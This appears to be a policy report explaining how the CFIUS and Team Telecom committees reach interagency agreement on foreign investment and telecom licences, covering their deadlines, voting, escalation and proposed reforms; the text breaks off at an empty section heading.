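# Interagency sign-off in CFIUS and Team Telecom: its effect on review times, and what it implies for AI release review

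## The two committees and their powers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) and Team Telecom are committees of US government agencies that look for national security risks in foreign business deals. CFIUS reviews foreign investments in American companies and property. Team Telecom reviews foreign participation in American telecommunications, such as a foreign owner's share of an undersea cable. On both committees, departments with different jobs try to agree on one position. Whether requiring agreement makes reviews slower or more careful also matters for AI, because several US agencies had a part in the release of AI models in 2026.

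### CFIUS

A 1975 executive order created CFIUS. Congress put the review process into law in 1988, amid worry about Japanese purchases of American defense-related firms. It established the committee itself in statute in 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates had proposed to buy the commercial operations of six US ports. A 2018 law widened the committee's reach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), CFIUS now covers deals that could give a foreign person control of a US business, and some smaller stakes in businesses involved with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It also covers some land deals, such as purchases close to a military base.

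Most companies that file with CFIUS do so by choice, to get the "safe harbor" that comes with clearance. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, it can reopen the case only in limited circumstances, but a deal that nobody filed stays open to review indefinitely. In 2025 the committee reviewed 347 filings, 140 of them short declarations and 207 full notices.

The Secretary of the Treasury chairs the committee. On its website, CFIUS lists eight other members:

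- the heads of the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State and Energy
- the US Trade Representative, who negotiates trade agreements
- the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, a White House office

Statute establishes the first seven seats, including Treasury's. The White House added the Trade Representative and the science office in *Further Amendment of Executive Order 11858 Concerning Foreign Investment* (2008). The Secretary of Agriculture joins for cases about farmland or the food industry. Five White House offices, including the National Security Council, observe and sometimes take part.

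The Secretary of Labor and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, also belong to the committee but have no vote. Under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the law on which CFIUS rests, the Director analyses the threat that a deal poses and has no other policy role. The committee must protect the independence of that analysis. If a deal would disturb the intelligence agencies' own operations, the Director may report that in a separate assessment. This arrangement presumably exists so that the person who describes the threat has no stake in the outcome.

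Under Section 721, CFIUS can negotiate conditions with the companies or impose them, and it can refer a case to the President, who may prohibit the deal. The President must first find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might act in a way that threatens national security, and must judge that other laws do not provide adequate authority to deal with the threat. Courts cannot review those findings. In 2008, only the President could suspend or prohibit a deal, as the Treasury Department's *CFIUS Reform* (2008) explained. Section 721 now also lets the committee suspend a deal during its review, but only the President can prohibit one.

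By the Congressional Research Service's count, presidents have used that power 11 times since 1990, and two of the orders never took effect. Conditions are far more common. CFIUS attached them to 25 notices in 2025 and was monitoring 234 sets of them at the end of that year. In seven other cases that year, the companies gave up the deal, either because CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or because they refused its terms. So a company before CFIUS mostly bargains over conditions, and both sides know that a presidential order could follow.

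### Team Telecom

Officially, Team Telecom is the "Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation" in the US telecommunications services sector. It was an informal working group for about two decades, until President Trump gave it a formal structure in April 2020 through *Executive Order 13913*.

It has three members: the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department and chairs the committee, and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security. The President may add others. Around them the order places a larger ring of advisors:

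- the Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce
- the Director of National Intelligence and the US Trade Representative
- the Administrator of General Services, who runs the government's property and purchasing agency
- the heads of the White House budget and science offices and of the Council of Economic Advisers
- the President's assistants for national security and for economic policy

These advisors have little to do with a routine case. If the members want to recommend refusing or revoking a licence, or want to attach conditions outside the committee's standard set, the chair must ask the advisors whether they object. If no agreement is reached, the three members still make the decision.

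The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses telecoms and broadcasting, refers applications to Team Telecom when a foreign investor holds 10 percent or more, directly or indirectly. The Justice Department's Q&A, *The Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation in the United States*, lists the main kinds of application: permissions to carry telecommunications traffic between the United States and other countries, licences to land an undersea cable on US territory, transfers of either, and requests to exceed the legal limits on foreign ownership of broadcasters and wireless carriers. Until 2026 every cable application went to Team Telecom, as the FCC noted in June of that year when it voted to change the practice. The new rules, published in July (FCC 2026), presumptively exempt a cable application from referral if it meets ten national security standards.

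Team Telecom has little formal power. Kent Bressie, a telecoms lawyer whose firm advises companies on these reviews, pointed out four days after the order that the committee has no statutory authority of its own (*President Trump Formalizes Team Telecom Process for Reviewing Foreign Investments*). It can tell the FCC that it has no objection to an application, or recommend that the FCC refuse the application or grant it on conditions. For an existing licence, it can recommend new conditions or revocation. The FCC, an independent agency that answers to Congress and not the President, then decides. In its rules for the new process, the FCC (2020) promised the security agencies an appropriate level of deference but kept the final decision on each licence.

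Although Team Telecom only advises the FCC, an applicant that needs a licence may have to wait for its review just as it would if the committee could block the deal. T-Mobile, for example, wants to pay $2 billion for half of a joint venture that would combine two fiber companies, and the FCC will not rule until Team Telecom has finished, according to Law360's *Team Telecom Probing T-Mobile's Plan To Buy Fiber Co. Stake*. Once the review ends, a telecom applicant that Team Telecom opposes can still make its case to the FCC, whereas if CFIUS and the President conclude that a deal is too dangerous, the law gives the companies almost no way to overturn that decision.

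### Why the agencies see cases differently

In December 2026 the Justice Department opened a 120-day review of a joint venture between Verizon and the British company BT. *Justice Department Begins National Security Review of Verizon-BT Applications* (Keith, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed in June to merge their businesses that run networks for multinational firms. The new company would serve customers in more than 180 countries. Team Telecom's deliberations are confidential, so outsiders can only infer what each agency thinks of the venture, but the agencies' missions make their likely questions fairly easy to guess.

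The Justice Department investigates crimes and foreign spies, often with court-approved wiretaps. In telecom cases, it routinely needs somebody at the carrier who can carry out such an order quickly, and it does not want a foreign owner to learn who is under surveillance. Ajit Pai, then chairman of the FCC, said the 2020 rules require applicants to name a US citizen or permanent resident as the contact for lawful requests, and he presented this as a way to speed up reviews (Pai (2020), *Statement of Chairman Ajit Pai*). The Defense Department would want to know whether the armed forces or their suppliers depend on the network. Homeland Security, which protects critical infrastructure, would look at what happens if the network fails or someone sabotages it.

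Other departments start from the benefits of foreign investment. The 2008 order on CFIUS commits the United States to support such investment "unequivocally", so far as national security allows, and the Treasury chairs the committee under this policy. President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025, which appears in CFIUS's *Laws and Guidance*, likewise calls for easier investment from allies that keep their distance from foreign adversaries. The Trade Representative and the State Department have reason to ask how Britain would respond to harsh terms for BT, and whether American carriers would face the same terms abroad. These officials can disagree without any of them being wrong, because Justice officials will have to answer for a wiretap that leaks and Treasury officials for an investor who goes elsewhere.

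Agencies can also disagree about the security risk. CFIUS breaks risk into three parts: the threat (whether the foreign party has the intention and the means to do harm), the vulnerability (what in the US business it could exploit) and the consequence (how bad the result would be). The Director of National Intelligence assesses only the threat. Two departments can therefore accept the same account of the threat and still disagree about whether the deal is safe, because one knows of a weakness in the business that the other thinks is minor.

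Each committee's membership determines which agencies' concerns carry the most weight. Economic agencies are full members of CFIUS, and one of them chairs it. On Team Telecom, they advise three security departments, which make the decisions. Bressie expected this to tilt telecom reviews toward restrictions and enforcement and away from building networks. Bressie was a lawyer for the companies under review and was predicting from the text of the order, before the new committee had handled any cases. Still, a committee with no economic department among its members seems unlikely to lean the other way.

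The two committees can also examine the same deal, since CFIUS covers joint ventures that give a foreign company control of a US business. (It is not known whether Verizon and BT have filed with CFIUS, which does not confirm or deny receiving filings.) All three members of Team Telecom also sit on CFIUS. The two reviews are officially independent, but according to Bressie, the Justice Department had made a policy of withholding its clearance in CFIUS until any related Team Telecom review was complete. Where the department applies this policy, CFIUS cannot clear a deal until Team Telecom has finished its review.

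### Terms and deadlines

Both committees work by *consensus*, which here means a common position that no participating agency still objects to. Consensus does not require a vote, and an agency can join it while privately preferring another outcome. A *sign-off* is an agency's recorded agreement to a proposed outcome, or its recorded lack of objection. Counting sign-offs therefore shows how many agencies accepted an outcome, but not how closely their staff studied the case.

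The *lead agency* runs a case, or negotiates its conditions and monitors them afterwards. If the agencies cannot agree, officials pass the dispute up to more senior people and finally to the President, a process called *escalation*. In CFIUS, the President decides the case. In Team Telecom, however, the members can settle a dispute by majority vote, and after certain contested votes the Attorney General must notify the President before the recommendation goes to the FCC.

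A *threat assessment* is the Director of National Intelligence's written analysis of the threat posed by the foreign party or by granting the licence. *Mitigation* means the conditions that a company accepts so that a risky deal or licence can go ahead, such as limits on who may access a network's controls. In telecom cases, mitigation is either a letter of assurances, which only the applicant signs, or a national security agreement, which the government also signs.

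*Tolling* pauses the countdown to a legal deadline. CFIUS's deadlines toll whenever the government's funding lapses, so a review that began shortly before a shutdown can take weeks longer than the time counted toward its deadline. Anyone comparing review times needs to know whether a figure includes tolled days.

The table gives the nominal deadlines, taken from CFIUS's timetable, section 721 and the White House's 2020 order. For a CFIUS notice that goes through every stage, they add up to 105 days, including 15 for the President's decision. Team Telecom's two stages add up to 210 days.

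| | CFIUS | Team Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts when | the Treasury accepts a complete notice | the Attorney General finds the applicant's answers complete |
| Threat assessment due | within 30 days | within 30 days |
| First stage | review, 45 days | initial review, 120 days |
| Second stage, if needed | investigation, 45 days | secondary assessment, 90 days |
| President's decision, if needed | 15 days | none; the FCC decides on the licence |

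## How a CFIUS case gets nine agencies' agreement

Suppose a French company wants to buy an American maker of industrial sensors, and the two companies send CFIUS a full notice. The committee's nine agencies then have 90 days, or 105 in extraordinary circumstances, to agree on what to do. The rules on who must agree are in section 721, the executive order on CFIUS that the White House rewrote in 2008, and Treasury regulations, and they differ a good deal from step to step. A single agency can open an investigation, for example, but closing the case requires signatures from two agencies and, in practice, no remaining objection from the other seven.

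### From filing to day 45

The notice goes first to the Treasury alone. Treasury staff pass it to the other agencies only after judging it complete, and the next business day is day 1 of the review, according to CFIUS's timetable. The usual reasons for finding a notice incomplete, according to CFIUS's answers to common questions, include a vague account of what the companies sell or how they have structured the deal, missing addresses for the American business and a missing certification. The days companies spend fixing these problems do not count toward any deadline. The Treasury also names a lead agency for each case. Suppose it picks the Energy Department here, because power plants use the sensors.

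Before it accepts the notice, the Treasury can ask the Director of National Intelligence to start the threat assessment. Section 721 requires the Director to gather the views of every intelligence agency that the deal affects and to identify gaps in what they have collected. If the Director analysed all the foreign parties within the previous 12 months, he or she can provide a shorter summary of basic threat information instead. If the assessment of the French buyer arrives on day 30, the last day allowed, the other agencies have about two weeks to combine it with what they know about the sensor maker.

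Meanwhile, the agencies question the companies. The White House's 2008 order lets any member make its own inquiries, but a member may contact the companies only through the lead agency or in its presence. So if the Defense Department wants to know which weapons makers buy the sensors, Energy has to pass on the question or be present when it is asked. The companies have three business days to answer, unless the Staff Chairperson, the Treasury official who runs the process, grants more time in writing. If they miss the deadline, CFIUS may reject the notice. CFIUS often asks about the American company's cyber products, its place in supply chains and its research in fields such as artificial intelligence, even where these are a sideline. The order sets no limit on the number of questions, and an answer to one department can easily lead a second to ask more.

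The agencies use the answers to analyse the threat, the vulnerability and the consequence. Section 721 requires this analysis before the committee suspends a deal, imposes conditions on it or refers it to the President. A member who sees an unresolved national security concern must recommend one of those steps and propose the analysis or contribute to it. A member with no concern has neither duty, so under these rules objecting to a deal takes more work than accepting it, although an agency can put off most of that work until after day 45.

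### How one member can force an investigation

By day 45, the committee must either close the case or open an investigation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination not to undertake an investigation*, a decision not to investigate ends the case, and a Treasury official informs the companies in writing.

One member agency can prevent this by telling the Staff Chairperson that it believes the deal threatens national security and that the threat has not been mitigated. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of whether to undertake an investigation* then requires an investigation. If Defense is worried about the sensor maker's military customers, it can keep the case open for another 45 days even if the other eight agencies are ready to clear the deal. Only the ex officio members, the Secretary of Labor and the Director of National Intelligence, lack this power.

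Congress did not write this trigger into the statute. Section 721 requires an investigation if:

- the review finds an unmitigated threat to national security
- the deal would give a foreign government control of the business
- the deal would give a foreign person control of critical infrastructure, with a risk that the companies have not mitigated
- the lead agency recommends an investigation and the committee concurs

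The White House added the single-member trigger in 2008, "in addition to the circumstances described in the Act", and the Treasury's regulation repeats it. A future president could therefore drop the trigger without new legislation, though the Treasury would also have to change its regulation.

The Treasury and the lead agency can excuse a foreign government's purchase from investigation if both find that it will not impair national security. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only the head or deputy head of each department can make that finding, and the two departments cannot excuse a deal if another CFIUS member wants to investigate it.

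CFIUS investigated 114 of the 207 notices it reviewed in 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) reports that about 70 percent of the deals CFIUS reviewed over five years, including those filed as short declarations, were approved in the first stage. Deals with foreign-government buyers go to investigation by default, so an investigation does not always mean that an agency objected. Since the deliberations are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 114 investigations began because a single member objected.

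### Who signs to close a case

When CFIUS clears a notice, the Secretary of the Treasury and the head of the lead agency must certify to Congress that, "in the determination of the Committee", no national security concerns remain unresolved. If the case ends with the review, section 721 lets the two department heads delegate the signature to Senate-confirmed presidential appointees, such as assistant secretaries. After an investigation, they can delegate it only to their deputies. The certification goes to the party leaders in both chambers and to senior members of the committees that oversee CFIUS and the lead agency. If the business is critical infrastructure, it also goes to the senators and the representative from the place where the business is based.

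Only two of the nine agencies sign the certification that the statute requires for a clearance, but they vouch for the whole committee. If Defense still objected to the sensor deal, the deputy secretaries of the Treasury and Energy would have to tell congressional leaders that no concerns remained while knowing that Defense had one. Few officials would want to defend that later, especially if the deal went wrong. This is probably the main reason a clearance needs every member's consent in practice.

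The table sets out who decides at each step, and how far down a department the decision can go.

| Step | Who decides | Lowest rank allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an investigation | any one voting member; or the lead agency, if the committee concurs | the member's designee |
| Excusing a foreign government's purchase from investigation | the Treasury and the lead agency, jointly | deputy secretary |
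| Certifying a clearance after the review | the Treasury and the lead agency, for the committee | Senate-confirmed appointee |
| Certifying a clearance after an investigation | the Treasury and the lead agency, for the committee | deputy secretary |
| Proposing conditions to the companies | the committee | no special rank |
| Extending an investigation by 15 days | the Treasury, at the lead agency's request | deputy secretary |
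| Prohibiting the deal | the President | the President |

### Conditions need a second agreement

An agency with a concern often wants conditions rather than a prohibition. Suppose Defense would accept the sensor deal if the French owner had no access to the designs of sensors used in military equipment. Before Defense can propose this to the companies, the 2008 order requires it to give the committee a written statement that describes the risk, taking the Director's threat assessment into account, and lists the measures that Defense considers "reasonably necessary". The lead agency can start negotiating only if the committee agrees that conditions are appropriate and approves the ones on the list.

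The companies will probably want changes. They might offer to keep the designs on a separate computer system instead of creating the separate subsidiary with an American board that Defense had asked for. As the lead agency bargains, it has to keep the committee informed and tell the chair about any important step early enough for the other members to change or stop it. The committee then has to decide again, because Section 721 bars it from entering into an agreement unless it determines that the terms resolve the security concerns. It has to consider whether the terms will work, whether anyone can verify that the companies are complying, and whether the government can monitor and enforce the terms.

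The agencies therefore agree twice, first on what to demand and later on what the companies have accepted. The second agreement can be harder to reach because by then the agencies are arguing over particular clauses. An agency that was content with a general promise to protect the designs may object to the wording, and the agency that has to monitor the terms for years has good reason to insist on ones it can check. The deadlines keep running throughout. If the committee approves Defense's list on day 60, the lead agency has 30 days left to negotiate the terms and get the other agencies to accept them.

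The 2008 order forbids a department from applying pressure by making its use of other legal powers over the companies depend on how it acts in CFIUS. Departments keep those powers during a CFIUS case, including the power to make contracts with the companies.

### When the agencies cannot agree

If an investigation is about to run out of time, the lead agency can ask for 15 more days. The head or deputy head of that agency must sign a written request, and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of the Treasury must find that the circumstances are extraordinary. CFIUS can extend each investigation only once. Only the lead agency can make the request, so in the sensor case Defense would have to persuade Energy to ask. Wiley calls the extension rarely used. CFIUS granted it eight times in 2025, when three lapses in government funding paused its deadlines for more than 120 days in total.

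After that, a deadlock goes to the President. The 2008 order requires the committee to send the President a report if it is "unable to reach a decision" on whether to recommend suspending or prohibiting the deal. In December 2024, CFIUS referred Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel to the President because its members could not agree. The committee must also send a report when it recommends a suspension or prohibition, or when it wants the President to decide for some other reason. It can refer a case at any point, without waiting for its own time to run out.

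The longest path within one filing is therefore 120 days: 45 of review, 45 of investigation, 15 of extension and 15 for the President. (Team Telecom's 120-day limit for initial review is unrelated.) The wait can be longer because this total leaves out the time before the Treasury accepts the notice and any days when the deadlines are paused. A deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday also moves to the next business day. With the committee's approval, the companies can withdraw the notice and file again, which restarts the count.

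### Why the rules contain no unanimity requirement

CFIUS once had an explicit unanimity rule, which President Reagan added to its executive order in 1988. Under the older text of the order, in the National Archives' *Executive Order 11858* (1975), only a "unanimous decision" could close a case without an investigation. If one member disagreed, the chair had to send the dispute to the President within 25 days of receiving the notice. The chair also had to report to the President if an investigation ended without a unanimous recommendation.

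The 2008 order replaced that text and dropped the word "unanimous", which Section 721 does not use either. The statute mentions "consensus" only where it covers the committee's failure to reach one. Members who favor another recommendation must then justify it in writing and, where appropriate, support it with their own risk analysis. The statute calls the two ex officio members "nonvoting", which implies that the others vote, but unlike the 2020 order for Team Telecom, it does not set a majority they must reach.

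A chair could perhaps argue that a majority is enough for a "determination of the Committee", since the text does not clearly rule this out. But a single objector can already force an investigation, and the chair would still have to certify to Congress that no concerns remained. Sending the case to the President would be safer for the chair than overruling a colleague on national security.

Each member can therefore delay a deal but cannot prohibit it. In the sensor case, Defense can insist on an investigation and then refuse to drop its objection. The other agencies can try to change its mind, agree to conditions that satisfy it, or let the President decide. The deadlines limit the delay within one filing, and a department that keeps objecting has to explain itself in writing and risks the President deciding against it. But a delay alone can end a deal, for example if the companies' financing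 expires.

The 2008 rewrite also made it easier for an agency to object early. Under the 1988 text, a member who insisted on an investigation against the committee's wishes put the dispute before the President within weeks, so a department had to be ready to defend its view there. Now the same objection leads to up to 45 more days of committee work, and the President may never hear of it. This presumably spares the White House many minor disputes, but it also lets a department ask for more time on a fairly weak suspicion.

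### The Heifetz and Grotto proposals

In October 2025, Heifetz and Grotto, a CFIUS lawyer and a former National Security Council official, published *CFIUS and the "America First" Investment Policy*. The paper, for which they consulted dozens of lawyers, makes nine recommendations that the administration could carry out without Congress. Several would reduce the number of deals that companies have to file or analyse. For example, CFIUS would stop treating ordinary encryption as a technology that can make a filing mandatory, exempt harmless corporate reorganizations, and publish anonymized versions of its decisions on which deals it covers. Other recommendations would change how the agencies reach agreement once a case is open.

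Heifetz and Grotto argue that the balance inside the committee has shifted toward security. The Treasury, Commerce and State Departments and the Trade Representative often used to push for approval, citing the country's commitment to open investment, but that commitment mattered less as security worries grew. Officials now have an incentive to ask about even remote risks. They fear criticism for approving a deal with even a slight link to China but are reluctant to block it, so they impose conditions. Heifetz and Grotto say these conditions often protect the officials more than the country, and report that many government officials acknowledge this.

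The paper's main remedy would bar CFIUS from proposing conditions unless the deputy secretary of each lead agency had certified in writing that they were necessary and tailored to the risk. (The wording is "narrowly tailored" in the paper's summary but "appropriately tailored" in its body, which would be easier to satisfy.) The conditions would lapse after five years unless the deputies made the same findings again.

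Requiring a deputy secretary to approve conditions before the companies see them might stop some weak demands, since staff would have to defend them to a busy superior. But the committee already has to approve a written statement of the risk before anyone proposes conditions, and deputy secretaries already sign when a case closes after an investigation. The proposal would mostly make them sign earlier, and waiting for their signatures would leave less time for negotiation. Deputy secretaries are also political appointees, so they may fear public criticism at least as much as their staff do. If conditions became harder to get, a nervous department might insist on a prohibition instead.

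The case for a five-year limit is also mixed. It would force agencies to reconsider old conditions that nobody has reason to defend. But a foreign owner can be as much of a threat in year six as in year one, and section 721 already requires the Treasury and the lead agency to review conditions periodically and end those no longer needed. Wiley reports that CFIUS terminated 23 mitigation agreements in 2025 and entered into 15 new ones, so some old agreements end without an automatic limit.

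Heifetz and Grotto also want an "Efficiency Advocate" in the Treasury office that runs CFIUS, to weed out duplicate questions and push for faster decisions. The advocate would answer to the Treasury and could not stop another department from making its own inquiry, because the 2008 order guarantees that right. The more useful part of the idea may be an annual report on how many questions CFIUS asked, when the agencies first circulated draft conditions, and how long companies waited to hear that there was a concern. These figures would help show how much of a review the agencies spend agreeing among themselves.

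More boldly, Heifetz and Grotto suggest approving deals by default as one possible design. If CFIUS had cleared an investor in the past two years, that investor's next deal would be approved after 30 days unless CFIUS decided the deal needed more vetting or conditions. A senior official, such as a deputy secretary, could exempt a deal from the default if the American business was sensitive. An agency that did nothing would be treated as agreeing, whereas today an objection is enough to keep the case open. Two problems are that the Director's threat assessment may not arrive until day 30 and that section 721 requires a signed certification when a review of a notice ends in clearance. Heifetz and Grotto believe new regulations would be enough to make the change, but under the present statute two officials would still have to sign.

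The paper's evidence comes mainly from lawyers who represent companies before CFIUS. These lawyers see the questions and the conditions but not the classified intelligence behind them. Their accounts are therefore good evidence of how burdensome the process is, but much weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the changes would do no material harm to national security.

### What the 2025 policy and the Known Investor Program change

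The America First Investment Policy of February 2025 called for easier investment from allies and closer scrutiny of Chinese investment, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes. That May, the Treasury announced the Known Investor Program to speed up reviews for allied investors. Frequent investors now submit much the same information with each new deal, and the agencies review it again each time. Covington's *Efficiencies and Enforcement Trends in CFIUS and Related Regulations* (2026) describes this waste as a persistent feature of the process. Under the program, frequent investors would give CFIUS information about themselves before they had a deal to file.

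CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* reports that the Treasury began a pilot in mid-2025 with a small number of investors, whose names are confidential. The Treasury expected to introduce the full program in 2027, as Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*.

In February 2026, the Treasury Department published draft rules for joining the Known Investor Program. An investor would need to have filed at least three deals in the past three years and expect another within 12 months. It could not have its headquarters in an adversary country or have received notice from CFIUS in the past five years that it had broken a material condition or made a material misstatement. Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) points out that the criteria are not formally limited to particular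 countries.

If the French buyer belonged to the program, the agencies would already know who owned it, who sat on its board and what ties it had to adversary countries, so they could spend more of the 45 days on the sensor maker. They would still have to examine that company from the start, because the program covers only investors. Heifetz and Grotto similarly argue that an investor that is harmless as the owner of a fashion company may need a closer look when it buys a cybersecurity firm. The Treasury has also said that joining the program does not guarantee any particular outcome.

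Neither the policy nor the program changes who must agree. Any voting member can still force an investigation, the same officials must certify a clearance, and a deadlock goes to the President. The policy may affect how willing agencies are to use these powers, since a department that objects to an allied investor now has to explain why it is resisting a presidential priority. An investor with Chinese partners will probably find the agencies harder to satisfy. The Treasury has asked the public for ideas that would require new regulations or legislation, so the rules on agreement could change.

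Deals involving farmland or the food industry can need the consent of a tenth agency, the Agriculture Department. In July 2025, it signed a memorandum with the Treasury on how the two would work together. Under the regulation on investigations, any single member except an ex officio one can force an investigation, so the Agriculture Department can apparently do so too when its Secretary sits as a member.

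## How a Team Telecom case moves from referral to recommendation

On Team Telecom, two departments can outvote the third, so one objector cannot keep a case open as it can in CFIUS. But a case can still stall before the review clock starts. Executive Order 13913, issued in April 2020, gives the committee 120 days for an initial review and up to 90 more for a difficult case. The 120 days start only when the Attorney General, who chairs the committee, finds that the applicant has completely answered the committee's questions, and the order puts no limit on how long that can take.

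### Referral and the standard questions

Suppose an American company applies to the FCC for permission to carry calls and data between the United States and Brazil. Its largest investor is Portuguese and owns 30 percent of the company. The FCC will normally refer the application to Team Telecom because a foreign investor holds more than 10 percent.

The FCC (2020) designed its rules to get information to the committee early. A company must send the committee its answers to a set of standard questions by the day it applies. The questions cover ownership, relationships with foreign entities, finances, past compliance with the law, and the company's business and network. Some companies thought some of the required information went beyond what a security review needs. The security agencies replied that information about revenue, for example, can reveal links to foreign intelligence services or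 terrorist networks, and the FCC kept all five subjects.

The company must also certify that it will follow federal wiretap law, make communications and records available to American law enforcement, and keep its information accurate. The agencies used to negotiate promises like these with one applicant at a time. The FCC hoped that putting them in the application would leave staff more time for hard cases.

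After FCC staff accept the application, they publish a notice that serves as the referral. Team Telecom then has until the end of the public comment period to ask the FCC to defer its decision. If Team Telecom does not ask, the FCC can decide alone. The request must state whether Team Telecom has further questions specific to the company, which the FCC calls tailored questions. If it has none, the 120-day review starts on the day of the request. If it has some, it should send them within 30 days of the referral. If it misses that deadline, the FCC can start the 120-day review itself or grant more time.

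Some applications with foreign owners do not go to the committee at all. Under the 2020 rules, the FCC generally does not refer:

- purely formal changes that leave control of the company where it was
- applications where the only foreign owners are holding companies that Americans ultimately own and control
- applications to provide international service from a company that already has a mitigation agreement, will keep to it and has no new foreign owners
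- applications to provide international service from a company that the agencies cleared without conditions in the past 18 months and that has no new foreign owners

An earlier agreement or clearance did not exempt a new undersea cable from review, because the FCC thought each cable might carry its own risks. The FCC also refused to raise the 10 percent threshold to 25 percent or to promise faster reviews for investors from allied countries. It reasoned that a company from a friendly country can still be a security risk.

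The State Department and the Trade Representative only advise the committee, but they can also ask the FCC to wait if an application raises foreign policy or trade concerns. If those concerns are the only grounds for the review, the FCC counts the 120 days from the agency's request.

### Why the clock waits for complete answers

In December 2024, Team Telecom told the FCC that it had begun reviewing T-Mobile's purchase of wireless assets from UScellular, although the 120-day review period had not yet started. Communications Daily's *Team Telecom Starts Reviewing T-Mobile/UScellular* (2024) quotes the committee's promise to notify the FCC again once the chair had found the initial answers complete and the period could begin.

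In *How Team Telecom Can Conduct Faster Reviews in No-Risk Cases* (2023), David Plotinsky explains why CFIUS and Team Telecom start their clocks so differently. He ran the Justice Department office that handles both kinds of case and was closely involved in drafting the 2020 order. A CFIUS notice already contains most of what the agencies need, so CFIUS can accept a final notice within 10 days. An FCC application contains so much less that Team Telecom had to start almost from nothing when a case arrived. If the 120 days ran from the referral, a company could answer slowly and leave the agencies only a few weeks to study what it sent.

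Under the same rule, the agencies' own delays before the 120 days begin don't count either. Within days of the order, Bressie objected that the committee could keep sending questions "for months or years" before the 120 days began, and that the chair alone decides what counts as complete. The FCC's 30-day limit helps only a little because it covers sending the tailored questions, and the FCC said it would not limit the time the chair takes to find the answers complete. In 2016, the FCC had proposed to check the answers itself and start the clock at referral, but it dropped that plan after the order assigned the decision on completeness to the chair.

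The finding does not require a vote, so no other department can formally block it. A department with doubts can still ask the lead agency to send the company more questions. To outsiders, the resulting delay looks the same as one caused by an applicant who is slow to reply. Some disagreement between agencies may therefore happen before the clock starts, so the time it takes does not count toward any deadline.

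The standard questions were supposed to shorten this period. The FCC adopted them in 2021, but in April 2023 Plotinsky still described the change as pending and wrote that a 120-day review often took six to eight months in practice. The questions have probably helped since then. The FCC's draft order *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026) reports an average wait of 22 days between referral and initial review for six cable applications.

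### The initial review and the secondary assessment

The Director of National Intelligence must deliver the threat assessment within 30 days of the completeness finding or the chair's request, whichever comes first. The chair can therefore ask for the assessment while the company is still answering questions and have it ready on day 1. The Director can add to it later.

By day 120, the committee must find no current risk, find a risk that standard conditions would deal with, or decide that it needs a secondary assessment because standard conditions are not enough. The members and advisors have agreed on the standard conditions in advance, so a routine case needs the agreement of only three departments. These conditions can still be expensive for a company. Plotinsky mentions vetting foreign staff who have access to the network and keeping out certain Chinese equipment.

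Any department that proposes an outcome has to supply a written risk analysis, even if it proposes no action. In CFIUS, by contrast, a member with no concern can stay out of the analysis.

The secondary assessment must end within 90 days of the committee's decision to hold one. If the committee decides on day 60, it has until day 150. It gets the full 210 days only if it waits until day 120 to decide. Unlike in CFIUS, where one member can force an investigation, no single member can force a secondary assessment. The order has no rule for how the committee decides whether to hold one, since its voting rules cover only recommendations to the FCC and the choice to review an existing licence. Plotinsky wrote that the committee very rarely uses the secondary assessment.

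If the company fails to respond to later questions, the committee can extend either stage or recommend that the FCC dismiss the application, which the company may then refile. The order does not cap these extensions. A major amendment, such as a new investor, does not restart the 120 days, but the committee may ask for more time to review it. CFIUS's deadlines pause when government funding lapses, but the order has no such provision.

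If either stage ends and the FCC has heard nothing from the committee, the FCC can decide on the application by itself. But Plotinsky wrote in 2023 that the FCC "simply will not act" on a referred application without a recommendation, so this power probably gives the committee little reason to finish on time. The FCC's rules do make delays more visible. The committee has to report when it finds the applicant's answers complete, when it extends a stage, and why it needs a secondary assessment. It must then send an update every 30 days.

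### Who decides when the agencies disagree

The committee must seek consensus on every recommendation under the order. Senior officials from Justice, Defense and Homeland Security try first. If they fail, the Attorney General and the two secretaries decide by majority vote, and the Attorney General breaks any tie. With three members and two options, a tie can occur only if someone abstains, but the President may add members. The order has no explicit rule for when all three favor different options, though presumably the Attorney General would choose.

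Before 2020, a disagreement between departments meant stalemate, and China Mobile's application took eight years. Bressie expected the voting rules to reduce stalemates but also to make recommendations against applicants more likely, because two departments can now recommend a denial that the third opposes.

When the committee recommends clearance or standard conditions, the Attorney General sends the recommendation to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. NTIA then has seven days to pass it to the FCC.

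Recommending a denial, a revocation or non-standard conditions takes longer because the advisors may object. The Attorney General must notify them and share the committee's analysis, and they have 21 days to reply. If any of them opposes the recommendation, senior officials from the member and advisor agencies confer. If they can't agree, the Attorney General takes the dispute to the heads of those agencies. The agency heads have until 30 days after the original notice to resolve a dispute over an application, or 60 days if the recommendation is to revoke an existing licence or add non-standard conditions to it. An advisor who objects to a denial on the 21st day leaves them nine days to settle the matter. If they still disagree, only the three committee members vote, and the Attorney General again breaks any tie.

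After a vote on any of these stronger measures, the Attorney General has seven days to notify the President and report who was opposed. The same duty applies when the majority votes to clear an application that one member wanted to deny. The FCC may not learn of the recommendation until 15 days after the President does. If the agencies settle everything by consensus, the President does not have to be notified.

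The FCC calls this escalation to the President, but the order does not require a presidential decision. Bressie reads the order as implying that the President could use the interval to tell the agencies what to do. If the President does nothing, the recommendation goes ahead, whereas the President must decide a deadlocked CFIUS case.

### Which steps fall inside the 210 days

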